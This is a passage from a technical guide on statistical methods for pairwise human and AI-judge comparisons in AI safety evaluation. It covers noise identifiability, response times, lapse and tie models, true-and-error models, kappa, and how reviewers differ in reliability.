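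With 30 judgements, the standard error of an observed 80% is about 7 percentage points, so a difference of half a point is too small to detect. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing 80% from 80.5%, a panel would need roughly 40,000 judgements of A against C, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly. Thurstone thought that comparing the errors left by different noise distributions might lead to a fundamental discovery in psychological measurement, but a safety panel cannot supply enough data for that comparison.

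The logistic and normal models differ more when two systems are far apart. If seven systems were ranked so that each had a two-thirds chance of beating the one just below it, the logistic model would give the bottom system a 1.5% chance of beating the top one, and the normal model 0.5%. A developer who wants to predict how often reviewers will prefer a much more dangerous system should be cautious about either model's estimate, because it depends heavily on the assumed curve.

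The logistic model is the better default. Its formula needs no numerical integration, and *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) reports that researchers have extended it to handle ties, order effects and differences between judges. Its scores are larger than the normal model's (1.386 against about 0.85 for the gap between A and C) only because the two models use different units.

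### Why choices alone cannot reveal the amount of noise

The formula depends on the scores and the noise only through the ratio (s_A − s_B)/σ. Doubling every score and the noise together therefore leaves every choice probability unchanged, and doubling the noise alone has the same effect as halving every score difference. Collecting more judgements can't distinguish larger noise from smaller score differences, because both predict the same data. Statisticians say that the noise parameter is not identified.

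Analysts fix the scale by setting σ to 1, as the fit above did implicitly. The gap of 1.386 between A and C is therefore measured in units of the reviewers' noise. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding 5 to every score doesn't change the choice probabilities.

Suppose a panel judges A safer than C 80% of the time in March and 67% of the time in June. The fitted gap falls from 1.386 to 0.693. The reviewers may have become twice as noisy, perhaps from fatigue, or they may now see half as much difference between the systems. Repeating comparisons within each session does not show which change occurred. If a reviewer's two answers are independent, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which depends only on the choice probability p, and so on the same ratio of perceived difference to noise.

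Unequal noise can also distort the distances within a single ranking. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone described three specimens, A, B and C. Impressions of B fluctuate 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C fluctuate 1.5 times as much as impressions of B. The distance from B to C is also 1.5 times the distance from A to B. People would judge B better than A 71% of the time and C better than B equally often, so a model with equal noise would place the three at equal distances.

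Without an assumption about the noise, we cannot even infer from choices which system has the higher score. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives the example of a person choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person's appetite for risk varies between occasions, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. But the gamble is worth slightly more to them on average, because when they prefer it, they prefer it strongly.

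In safety comparisons, the system that wins more often could easily be less safe on average. In an invented example, A seems one point safer than B in 20 of 30 judgements, but three points less safe in the other ten because it gave away something dangerous. A wins two thirds of the comparisons but is on average a third of a point less safe. Both standard models rule this out because they assume symmetric noise. Asking reviewers a follow-up question about the size of the difference would help to reveal such cases.

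### What response times add

People usually decide faster when the options differ more. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this pattern in place of assumptions about the noise. They suppose that the reviewer's momentary impressions on each occasion determine both the choice and the time taken, and that a larger difference between those impressions produces a faster answer. They don't need to know exactly how the time depends on the difference.

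Their main result is a test that an analyst can apply to a table of times. If, at every cut-off time, the reviewer has chosen A at least as often as B among the judgements completed by then, A's score is at least as high as B's, whatever the shape of the noise. In the invented case above, the ten judgements in favour of B would come quickly because B's advantage in them is large. B would therefore lead early on, so the test would be inconclusive despite A's 20 wins.

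If the noise is also symmetric and has the same distribution for every pair, response times can be used to predict choices for a pair that nobody compared. Suppose reviewers compared A with C and B with C, with choice probabilities of 80% and two thirds, but never compared A with B. Predicting the choice between A and B takes three steps.

1. Take the percentile 1/(2 × 2/3), the 75th, of the times for judgements that favoured B over C. Say it is nine minutes.
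2. Find the share of judgements favouring A over C that took no more than nine minutes. Say it is 20 out of 24, or 83.3%.
3. Multiply that share by A's choice probability against C: 0.833 × 0.8 = 0.667.

The predicted probability of choosing A over B is two thirds, and this prediction doesn't require choosing between the normal and logistic curves. The times are invented to match the running example.

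Response times still do not give the noise an absolute unit, because the relationship between impressions and seconds is unknown. If that relationship stayed fixed between March and June, response times could help show whether a panel reviewer's noise had doubled or the difference the reviewer saw had halved. Both changes would have the same effect on how often the reviewer picks A. But doubled noise would make the reviewer answer faster, because large momentary differences would be more common, while a halved difference would make the reviewer answer more slowly.

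The evidence for using times this way comes mostly from short laboratory tasks. In *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, people chose between money now and more money later, and estimates of their patience based only on times were nearly identical to those based on their choices. Reviewers of safety transcripts spend much of their time reading, so a slow answer may just mean a long transcript. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their test tolerates extra variation in the times if it is unrelated to the impressions, but transcript length may be related to them. If the cases on which B does better are also longer, pooled times will be misleading. Using repeated judgements of the same frozen transcripts avoids that problem, and recording times takes almost no effort.

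Another way to estimate the noise is to use objects whose true values are known. Duffy and Smith (2020), in *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, had people choose among lines whose lengths the experimenters knew. Safety has no comparable measure, so a developer who plants a dangerous instruction in one of two otherwise identical transcripts knows which is less safe, but not by how much.

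### Lapses: errors that ignore the difference

Reviewers sometimes press the wrong button or stop reading properly. The score model handles these errors badly because it makes mistakes rarer as the gap between two systems' scores grows, while a wrong click is about as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one. A single wrong click on an obvious pair can noticeably pull the scores together, because it counts as evidence that the systems were closer than they looked.

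A lapse model assumes that the reviewer guesses in a constant share λ of judgements and otherwise follows the score model:

P(A over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × F((s_A − s_B)/σ).

The same formula covers a reviewer who occasionally answers the reverse of what they meant, which could happen with a question such as "Which is less safe?" Reversing 5% of answers has the same effect as guessing on 10%.

The running example cannot show whether reviewers lapsed. With a lapse rate λ of 10%, scores that match the first two pairs predict that A beats C in 79.3% of comparisons, compared with 80% without lapses. The score gap between A and C would rise from 1.39 to about 1.6, and we could not tell from the data which figure is right. Estimating λ requires pairs with an obvious answer. If reviewers get 95% of those right, the lapse rate is about 10%, because half of guesses are correct by luck.

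Analysts should include a lapse rate when the study has easy pairs and reviewers still make mistakes on them. If the study has no easy pairs, it is safer to refit the scores with a few plausible lapse rates and report how much the scores change. If inattentive reviewers tend to click on one side, their errors don't split evenly between the two sides, and the model also needs a position term.

### When the ranking itself varies

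The score model treats variation in choices as noise around one fixed set of scores. In a random-preference model, the reviewer has a definite ranking on each occasion, but the ranking changes between occasions or between reviewers. The probability of picking A over B is then the total probability of all rankings that put A above B.

The running example could come from an invented panel of 30 reviewers with no noise at all, each judging each pair once.

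| Ranking, safest first | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 16 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, A, C | 4 |
| C, B, A | 6 |

Twenty reviewers put A above B, 20 put B above C, and 24 put A above C. The Bradley-Terry model fits these counts perfectly and gives the same scores as before, but it misdescribes everyone on the panel. The six who rank C safest are not making errors and may have a different idea of safety.

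Thurstone thought it safe to pool judges unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. OpenAI's o1 comparison had signs of such a split, since some red teamers valued fuller refusals and others objected to detailed answers. A single reviewer can also shift between sessions, focusing on harmful detail in one and tone in the next.

A random-preference model is right when variation comes from changing criteria. It can also assign a choice a probability of zero, whereas the normal and logistic score models always assign a positive probability. If two transcripts are identical except that one adds working instructions for a poison, no sensible criterion ranks that one safer, so the probability of choosing it as safer should be zero. Errors on such pairs are therefore better explained as lapses.

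The drawback is that three pairwise proportions cannot determine all the model's unknowns. Three systems have six possible rankings, so the model has five free probabilities. The analyst needs each reviewer's judgements on all three pairs, preferably repeated. "Reviewers who differ in noise and in judgement" covers less demanding ways to let reviewers differ.

### Models for ties

If reviewers may call two systems equally safe, the analyst needs a model with three outcomes. The two common ones each add one parameter to Bradley-Terry. In the Rao-Kupper model, a reviewer declares a tie when their impressions of the two systems differ by less than a threshold τ. With θ = e^τ, A wins with probability π_A/(π_A + θπ_B), B wins with probability π_B/(π_B + θπ_A), and the remaining probability is that of a tie.

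Davidson's model instead gives ties a weight of their own, ν√(π_Aπ_B), alongside the strengths π_A and π_B. Dividing each of the three by their sum gives the probabilities, so

P(tie) = ν√(π_Aπ_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B)).

The tie parameter ν is zero if reviewers never tie. For two equally strong systems, the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν).

OpenAI's o1 comparison, with 59.75% wins for o1, 28.48% for GPT-4o and 11.76% ties, makes a convenient example. In Davidson's model the ratio of the strengths is the ratio of wins, 59.75/28.48 = 2.10. The tie parameter is

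ν = 11.76 / √(59.75 × 28.48) = 0.285.

With that value of ν, two equally safe systems would tie 12.5% of the time, only slightly more often than o1 and GPT-4o did. ν would probably be higher if OpenAI had not filtered out conversations where neither answer looked unsafe.

Other treatments of the same percentages give somewhat different strengths.

| Treatment of ties | Strength of o1 relative to GPT-4o | Gap in scores |
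|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2.10 | 0.74 |
| Rao-Kupper | 1.93 | 0.66 |
| Half a win to each system | 1.91 | 0.65 |

Data from a single pair of systems cannot show which tie model is right, because both models have two parameters and reproduce the observed percentages exactly. Their predictions diverge when the systems differ more in strength. If one system is ten times as strong as the other, the parameters fitted to the o1 data imply ties in 7.6% of comparisons under Davidson's model and 4.4% under Rao-Kupper. Choosing between the models therefore requires data from several pairs, some closely matched and some not.

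Under both models, ties become rarer as the gap in scores grows, and pairs with equal gaps have equal tie rates. These assumptions do not always hold, as data analysed by Cattelan show. At the Vienna University of Economics, 303 students compared six foreign universities in pairs and were allowed to state no preference. Barcelona's score was almost the same as Milan's and St. Gallen's. Cattelan's fitted model, a version of Rao-Kupper that uses the normal distribution, implies about 12% ties when Barcelona is compared with either one, but 22% of students expressed no preference between Milan and Barcelona, and only 8% between St. Gallen and Barcelona.

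Tang and colleagues found that rating gaps hardly predict draws on Chatbot Arena, so a single tie parameter may not fit every pair of systems. Analysts should compare observed and predicted ties for each pair, and give pairs separate tie parameters if one value doesn't fit.

The compromise suggested earlier, a forced choice followed by a question about the size of the difference, can be modelled by extending the threshold idea. If reviewers can call the difference large, small or "none that matters", there are six ordered answers, from "A, by a lot" to "B, by a lot". The model needs only two extra parameters, because the thresholds on B's side mirror those on A's and the middle one is zero. Reviewers may use words like "small" differently, and Cattelan describes versions of the model in which each reviewer has their own thresholds.

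## Estimating consistency from repeated judgements

In the running example, reviewers judged A safer than C in 24 of 30 comparisons, or 80%. This win rate does not show whether the same reviewers would answer the same way again. If every reviewer picks A with probability 0.8, two answers by the same reviewer match 68% of the time, but if 80% of the reviewers always pick A and the rest never do, the answers always match. An analyst can distinguish these cases only by asking the same reviewers the same question twice.

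The table gives the expected results for these two invented panels and for one that lies between them, as percentages of reviewers.

| Panel | A both times | A, then C | C, then A | C both times | Answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.8 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68% |
| 80% always pick A, 20% always pick C | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 87.5% prefer A, 12.5% prefer C, and everyone errs a tenth of the time | 71 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 82% |

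In every row, A wins 80% of the first judgements and 80% of the repeats.

### From reversals to an error rate

The match rate from the previous section, p² + (1 − p)², holds if a reviewer picks A with probability p on each occasion and the two answers are independent. When p is 0.8, the match rate is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

We can also think of the reviewer as having a fixed preference and answering against it with probability e. The answers then differ when exactly one of them is an error, so

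reversal rate = 2e(1 − e).

An analyst who observes a reversal rate r can estimate the error rate as e = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. A reversal rate of 18%, as in the third panel, gives (1 − √0.64)/2 = 0.10. The error rate is a little more than half the reversal rate because two errors on the same comparison produce matching judgements, which don't count as a reversal.

The two descriptions are equivalent for a single reviewer, with e equal to 1 − p if the reviewer prefers A, but they differ for a panel. A model with one score per system gives every reviewer the same p, so the win rate determines the match rate. The error-rate description allows reviewers to prefer different systems. If a share q of them prefer A, A's win rate is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. With a win rate of 80% and an error rate of 0.10, q is 0.875. A little over half of the 20% of judgements that favoured C came from reviewers who prefer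 C, and the rest were errors by reviewers who prefer A.

### The true-and-error model

Psychologists who study choices between gambles call the general version of this idea a true-and-error model. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) describes it as a model in which each person's "true" preference stays the same throughout a short session, and errors are independent of each other and equally likely on both showings. The simplest version also assumes that people who prefer A and people who prefer B make errors at the same rate, though that rate can differ between comparisons.

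That last assumption strongly affects the estimate. In Birnbaum's hypothetical data, 100 people answer the same question twice. Sixty-five choose A both times, 15 choose B both times and 20 switch, ten in each direction. If everyone has the same error rate, e is 0.113 and about 82% of people truly prefer A. If people who truly prefer A and people who truly prefer B can have different error rates, any share preferring A from about 65% to 85% fits the data perfectly. At 65%, people who prefer A err 3% of the time and people who prefer B err 35% of the time. Even with separate error rates, the model cannot fit the data if everyone prefers A.

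Unequal error rates are plausible in safety work. If preferring B depends on noticing a dangerous passage deep in A's transcript, a tired reviewer can easily miss it the second time. Reviewers who prefer A for its tone are less likely to make a mistake.

The assumptions imply that people should switch from A to B about as often as from B to A, which an analyst can check. If five people had switched from A to B and 20 from B to A, an analyst using Birnbaum's calculation would reject both versions of the model. In a safety panel, such an imbalance might mean that reviewers learned what to look for during the session and corrected their first answers.

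A "true" preference need not be correct. Birnbaum describes an earlier experiment in which some people chose between two gambles, one of which paid at least as much as the other whatever happened. Two participants chose the worse gamble in all 60 tests, although they were almost perfectly consistent in 720 other choices. They seem to have looked for the "safe" option without comparing the payoffs. A safety reviewer who always prefers the more cautious tone could make the same kind of mistake and still have an estimated error rate of zero.

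The true-and-error model makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, but it cannot predict the error rate for a pair that nobody has repeated. The score model can, because it ties the error rate to the gap between the two systems' scores. Under the logistic curve, an error rate of 0.10 corresponds to a gap of 2.2 times the noise parameter. If a pair has an obvious answer, the error rate is half the lapse rate.

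### Whether repeated answers are independent

Psychologists have argued over whether one person's repeated answers are independent. The dispute began with tests of transitivity that used only win rates and treated each answer as an independent draw with the same probabilities. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, shows how this assumption can fail, using an imaginary person who answers the same question twice in each of 20 sessions. The person picks A both times in the first eight sessions and B both times in the other 12. B's win rate is 60%, so independent answers would differ within a session 48% of the time, but this person's answers never do.

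In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the assumption, objecting that Birnbaum's tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates and that his findings did not replicate within the same participants. According to Birnbaum, they also claimed that the standard true-and-error model itself makes answers independent.

Birnbaum is right on this last point, because independent errors do not make the answers independent. Suppose a person answers the same question twice per session, truly prefers B in 63% of sessions, and errs in 11% of answers. They will pick B in 60% of their answers. If those answers were independent, they would pick B both times in 36% of sessions. The model predicts 50%, because the first answer is evidence of what the person prefers in that session. Birnbaum also cites experiments in which some people reversed all 20 of their choices between one block of questions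 and another, which would be extremely unlikely if their answers were independent.

Pooled answers from a safety panel are not independent when reviewers prefer different systems, so an analyst should not treat them as repeated flips of one coin. Independence is a more reasonable approximation for a single reviewer in a single session. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, extend the true-and-error model to preferences that drift (see "Testing whether preferences stay stable over time"). Fitting a true-and-error model to one person requires many answers, although *Individual true and error model* offers methods that use them more efficiently.

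### Correcting for chance

Two careless reviewers will sometimes agree by luck, and so will one careless reviewer on two occasions. Many studies therefore report a chance-corrected measure, usually called kappa:

κ = (observed match rate − match rate expected by chance) / (1 − match rate expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 when the answers always match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. The result can change greatly depending on how chance is defined. One option is to assume each answer is a coin flip, which gives matches half the time. Another is to assume answers are random but favour A as often as the panel does. If A's win rate is 80%, answers would then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

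| Panel | Match rate | κ against a coin-flipper | κ against the panel's own win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.8 | 68% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 80% always pick A, 20% always pick C | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 87.5% prefer A, 10% errors | 82% | 0.64 | 0.44 |

When kappa's baseline is the panel's own win rate, all the agreement that comes from everyone favouring A counts as chance. If every reviewer recognised the safer system 99% of the time, their answers would match 98% of the time and this kappa would still be zero. It measures how reliably reviewers or cases differ from one another, which can be useful to know but isn't repeatability. Kappa with chance agreement set at 50% does measure repeatability, but it equals (1 − 2e)² and so gives no information beyond the error rate e. It is clearer to report the reversal rate and the error rate, and to state the baseline if kappa is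 also reported.

### How repeatable experts are

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from specialists comparing machine translation systems. At WMT, a yearly contest, researchers ranked five translations of the same sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed, and each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons. The organisers repeated some sentences to the same researcher and showed some to several researchers. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, reanalysed the 2010 contest, in which the average kappa was 0.654 between a researcher's own repeated judgements and 0.494 between different researchers. The organisers assumed that judgements would match one third of the time by chance, so those figures correspond to match rates of about 77% and 66%. The ten comparisons from one ranking are not independent, so the data contain less information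 than the number of comparisons suggests.

Bojar and colleagues objected that the baseline treated "better", "worse" and "tied" as equally likely, although the researchers who made the comparisons had declared ties in only 16.8% of them. Using the actual shares raises the match rate expected by chance to 37.4% and lowers the kappa for repeats, pooled over all languages, from 0.633 to 0.609. The organisers had also included a human translation among the systems to catch careless judges. Nearly everyone ranked it at or near the top, so comparisons that included it were easy to repeat. Without them, kappa falls to 0.575.

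In *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees*, Vela and van Genabith (2015) had translation students redo part of the human evaluation from a later contest, with a tenth of the sentences repeated. Kappa averaged 0.745 for 17 people in a pilot study and 0.772 for 22 in the main study, compared with 0.649 for the researchers in the original contest. Individual match rates in the pilot ranged from 52% to 100%, averaging 80%.

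The pilot's reported kappa is too high. The paper computes the chance of a match by squaring the shares of "better", "worse" and "tied" and adding the squares. For three shares that sum to 1, this total is at least one third, but the paper reports chance rates as low as 0.095. If every chance rate is at least one third, the average kappa is at most 0.70. The students may still have judged more consistently than the researchers, but by a smaller margin than the paper reports.

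Radiologists show an even wider spread. Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024), in *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, asked five radiologists and a resident to rank CT scans by repeatedly choosing the better of two. Twenty-five scans appeared in both of two sets, which the doctors ranked at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when every scan gets the same rank both times and near 0 when the two ranks are unrelated. The doctors' values ranged from 0.078 to 0.826. Four of the six doctors were less repeatable when they marked scans from 1 to 5, which supports the earlier argument for comparisons, although one doctor was much more repeatable with marks (0.337 against 0.078).

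These correlations probably understate how repeatable the doctors' judgements were within a session. Their standards could have changed over the two weeks, and the other 25 scans differed between sets, which could shift a scan's rank even if the doctor judged it the same way. The software also skipped any comparison whose answer it could infer by assuming transitivity, so one stray choice could misplace a scan by several ranks.

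Individual differences also appear in experts' grades. In *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity*, therapists graded the same photographs of skin damage in two sessions. On images showing the whole treated area, individual therapists gave the same grade both times in between 45% and 85% of cases. An average over a panel can therefore hide a member whose answers are close to random.

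### Repeatability depends on how close the systems are

The same reviewer, with the same amount of noise, will look inconsistent on close pairs and reliable on distant ones. The Bradley-Terry model predicts how much:

| Gap in scores | Choice probability | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.41 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.69 | 67% | 56% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 68% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 82% |
| 2.94 | 95% | 90.5% |

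A reviewer's overall match rate depends as much on which pairs are compared as on the reviewer. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should expect a lower match rate than a developer comparing a frontier model with a weak model, even with the same reviewers.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found this pattern in AI judges, language models that compare answers in place of people. Each question had six answers, which came from models of very different ability for easy questions and from a single model for hard ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, gave inconsistent judgements on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones when the order of the answers changed. On safety questions alone, the figures were 10.0% and 26.8%.

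Feng and colleagues also report human inconsistency rates of 14.5% on easy pairs and 33.2% on hard ones. They gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that participants could not remember their earlier answers. The rates therefore combine disagreement between people with any position effect, and they do not measure how often one person would have changed their mind.

### Why reversals on distant pairs matter more

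A high reversal rate does little damage to a ranking if the reversals are all on close pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-likelihoods of the two possible answers differ by the gap in scores. If the gap is 0.1, the model gives the higher-scoring system a 52.5% chance of being preferred, and a reversal changes the log-likelihood by 0.1. If the gap is 3, the chance is 95% and a reversal changes the log-likelihood by 3. The model can fit a reversal on a pair with a wide gap only by pulling the scores together, while reversals on close pairs mostly average out.

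Brocai and Becker tested the argument on six fairly small AI judges and two collections of 200 texts. One collection held reading passages that teachers had compared by how easy they were to understand, and the other held student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. Each judge saw each pair twice, with the positions swapped the second time. The researchers sorted the pairs by how far apart people had placed the texts, and checked how well each judge's ranking matched the human one. The table shows the results for four of the judges on the reading passages.

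| Judge | Same answer, all pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

The first two judges have almost the same overall consistency, but GPT-5.4-mini ranks the passages much better. Gemma-3-4B reversed 78% of its answers and still produced a ranking nearly as good as GPT-5.4-nano's.

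Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, the quality of the ranking had a correlation of 0.897 with consistency on the most distant pairs, 0.559 with consistency on all pairs, and 0.245 with consistency on the closest pairs. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, and the test probably overstates its significance because there are only 12 points and each judge contributes two of them. The pattern holds without the very erratic Gemma-3-4B, with the published table giving correlations of about 0.85 for distant pairs and only 0.24 for all pairs.

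The study is weaker evidence about random noise. The four open-weight judges ran deterministically, so an exact repeat would have given the same answer. Their reversals must all come from swapping the order of the texts, an effect covered in "Testing whether the order of presentation changes the answer". The distances also come from human ratings, so a judge that reverses its answer on a pair people place far apart may be applying a different standard, under which the texts are close.

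Repeating exactly the same question usually reveals little about AI judges, because most of their answers stay the same. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, ran 12 models three times on the same pairs of arguments, and at most 7.75% of the answers changed. The smaller models were more consistent but less accurate. In *MedKIT* (2026), AI judges scored the same ten medical items five times each and mostly gave identical scores. People's answers vary more, so exact repeats are more informative for a panel of experts.

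The mathematical argument doesn't depend on who is judging, so it applies to human reviewers too. A safety panel should report reversals separately for close and distant pairs, using the fitted scores or the reviewers' own answers about the size of the difference to decide which pairs are close. When a reviewer reverses a judgement on a distant pair, the panel should look more closely at the transcripts and at the reviewer. Close pairs still matter if the aim is to tell whether a new model is slightly safer than the last one. Brocai and Becker accept that these pairs will matter more as the systems being ranked become more alike.

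### Comparing the repeats with the fitted model

A fitted choice model predicts a match rate for every pair. Comparing these predictions with the match rates in actual repeated judgements shows what the model's noise consists of. Suppose the reviewers in the running example judge all 90 comparisons again in the same arrangement. The observed matches in this example are invented.

| Pair | Fitted choice probability | Matches predicted | Matches observed |
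|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 66.7% | 16.7 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| B and C | 66.7% | 16.7 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| A and C | 80% | 20.4 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

The reviewers' judgements were much more repeatable than the model predicts. There were 75 matches, compared with a prediction of about 54, a difference of more than four standard deviations.

The model's mistake is to give every comparison of A and B the same choice probability. If A is clearly safer on some cases and B on others, or if reviewers have different standards, the individual probabilities vary around their average. The expected match rate is then

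p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2 × variance of p,

where p̄ is the average choice probability. For A and B, the observed 80% exceeds the predicted 55.6% by 24.4 percentage points, so the variance is 0.122 and the standard deviation about 0.35. Many of the individual probabilities must be close to 0 or 1.

The true-and-error model leads to the same conclusion. Six reversals in 30 repeats give an error rate of 11%, but B won a third of the judgements, so only about a quarter of B's wins were errors. In the rest, the reviewer thought B safer on that case and would probably have said so again. The ranking of A, B and C is unaffected, but most of the variation attributed to noise was variation between cases or reviewers. To separate these two sources, we need to compare different reviewers' answers on the same case, because repeats alone aren't enough.

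If the match rate is clearly below the prediction, something probably changed between the showings. Reviewers may have become tired or adopted a new standard, or the positions may have been swapped in the repeats. As long as each comparison keeps its own choice probability, variation between comparisons can only raise the expected match rate.

### How many repeats are needed

To estimate a reversal rate of about 18% to within 5 percentage points, a study needs roughly

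n = 1.96² × 0.18 × 0.82 / 0.05² ≈ 227

repeated comparisons. This would put the error rate between about 7% and 13%. At ten minutes per comparison, the repeats alone would take 38 hours of reviewers' time. The formula assumes that repeats are independent, so the number grows if each reviewer contributes many of them, for the same reason as in the earlier calculation for win rates.

The invented plan for three systems has 18 repeats. At the same reversal rate, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points, so the estimate would be precise enough to detect a panel that answers at random but not to compare two panels. Each reviewer has six repeats, and one reversal in six is compatible with a true reversal rate from 0.4% to 64%. Assessing individual reviewers requires far more repeats per person, or a model that also uses data from the rest of the panel.

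### Three ways to overstate repeatability

A reviewer who remembers an earlier answer may simply give it again. If the true reversal rate is 18% and reviewers copy a remembered answer on a third of the repeats, the observed rate falls to 12% and the estimated error rate falls from 10% to 6.4%. Birnbaum's designs place many other questions between the two showings of a question. An analyst can also compare repeats after shorter and longer gaps, or ask reviewers at the end which cases they recognised. Fewer reversals among the recognised cases would suggest copying, although memorable cases may also be easier to judge.

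Repeating only easy pairs has a similar effect. Suppose half of a study's comparisons have a choice probability of 60% and half have 95%. The overall reversal rate is about 29%, but repeating only the second kind will give 9.5%. If the study deliberately repeated some kinds of pair more often than others, the analyst should weight the results to match the full set of comparisons. It is also better to convert reversals into error rates separately for each kind of pair. In this example the average error rate is 22.5%, but converting the pooled reversal rate gives only 17%.

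The repeats may also come mostly from a few people. Vela and van Genabith found that only 12 of the 38 researchers who judged English-to-German translations at WMT in 2013 had any repeats, and that those 12 had between 3 and 240 repeated sentences each. A pooled figure from such data mostly describes the people with the most repeats. Giving every reviewer the same number of repeats avoids this and shows whether the panel's reversals are spread evenly or come from one or two members.

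## Reviewers who differ in noise and in judgement

Suppose three reviewers made the 30 comparisons of A and C in the running example, ten each. Two of them picked A every time, and the third, Carla, picked A only four times, which gives the example's count of 24 to 6. Carla may have been careless, or she may have read as closely as her colleagues and given more weight to a risk that C handles better. The pooled count is the same in both cases, but her six votes for C are nearly useless as evidence if she was careless and important if she wasn't.

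Experts often weigh the same considerations differently. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) examined reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its reviewers score each paper on contribution, soundness and presentation, and also give an overall rating. Kitch and Shah estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three scores into a rating, then compared each reviewer's rating with the rating that the group's rule would give. Under a simplified model of how the conference decides, removing these differences would change nearly 16% of decisions. That figure probably includes some noise, since a careless overall rating also departs from the group's rule.

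### A discrimination parameter for each reviewer

To let reviewers differ in noise, the analyst gives each reviewer r a discrimination parameter d_r:

P(r picks A over B) = F(d_r(s_A − s_B)).

This is the earlier choice model with a separate noise parameter for each reviewer, σ_r = 1/d_r. A reviewer with a large d reacts strongly to even a small gap in scores, and one with a d of zero chooses at random. In the logistic model, d acts as a power on the odds. Suppose the gap between A and C gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A when d is 1. A d of 1.5 raises the odds to 8 to 1, so the reviewer picks A 89% of the time. A d of 0.5 lowers them to 2 to 1, so the reviewer picks A 67% of the time.

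A panel with equal numbers of both kinds would pick A 78% of the time instead of 80%, so pooling moves the scores slightly closer together. Pooling also wastes information. On a close pair, a judgement from a reviewer with a d of 1.5 carries nine times as much information about the gap as one from a reviewer with a d of 0.5, because the information grows with the square of d.

The analyst has to fix the scale before estimating anything, because doubling every d and halving every gap between scores leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the scores sum to zero and the d values multiply to 1. It also requires every d to be positive, because reversing the sign of every d and every score would leave the probabilities unchanged too. At least two systems must have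 different scores, or d would have no effect on the choices.

A reviewer's d is therefore relative to the panel. A reviewer with a d of 1 is typical of the panel, but the whole panel may be noisy. Adding one very careful reviewer lowers everyone else's d.

### Why a sincere dissenter can look noisy

Because all reviewers share one set of scores, d measures how closely a reviewer's choices follow the panel's ranking. If a reviewer judges ten cases for each pair and always ranks C safest, then B, then A, the best-fitting d is negative. The model doesn't allow negative values, so the estimate is zero, the same as for a reviewer who flips a coin and splits every pair 5–5.

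Repeated judgements would distinguish the dissenter from the coin-flipper, since the dissenter would give the same answer every time and the coin-flipper's answers would match only half the time. The model can't use this difference because it treats a repeat as another judgement of the same two systems.

It can also miss disagreement altogether. A reviewer who always ranks A first, C second and B last contradicts the panel on every comparison of B and C, but gets a d of about 1.1, slightly above average.

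### Estimating reviewer quality step by step

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) models noisy raters differently, with a method called BBQ that gives each human rater a quality q. The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. This is the earlier lapse model with a separate lapse rate, 1 − q, for each rater.

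The two descriptions differ most on obvious pairs. A reviewer with a d of 0.5 and one with a q of 0.56 both pick A over C 67% of the time. If the gap in scores were 5, the first would pick the safer system 92% of the time and the second only 77%, because the second sometimes guesses at random, and guesses are wrong just as often on easy pairs. A low d describes someone who misses fine differences, and a low q describes someone who isn't paying attention.

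BBQ estimates the strengths and qualities together:

1. Start with a strength for every item and a quality for every rater.
2. Give each judgement a weight, the probability that it was a real judgement and not a coin flip. This is qp / (qp + (1 − q)/2), where p is the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer the rater gave.
3. Set each rater's quality to the average weight of their judgements, after adding ten imaginary judgements of which nine were real. These come from the paper's prior, the assumption about raters that it makes before seeing data.
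4. Update the strengths by the usual Bradley-Terry procedure, counting each win at its weight and including a prior that discourages extreme strengths.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the scores barely move.

Each round fits the data and the priors at least as well as the last, but the procedure may converge to a solution that is not the best overall.

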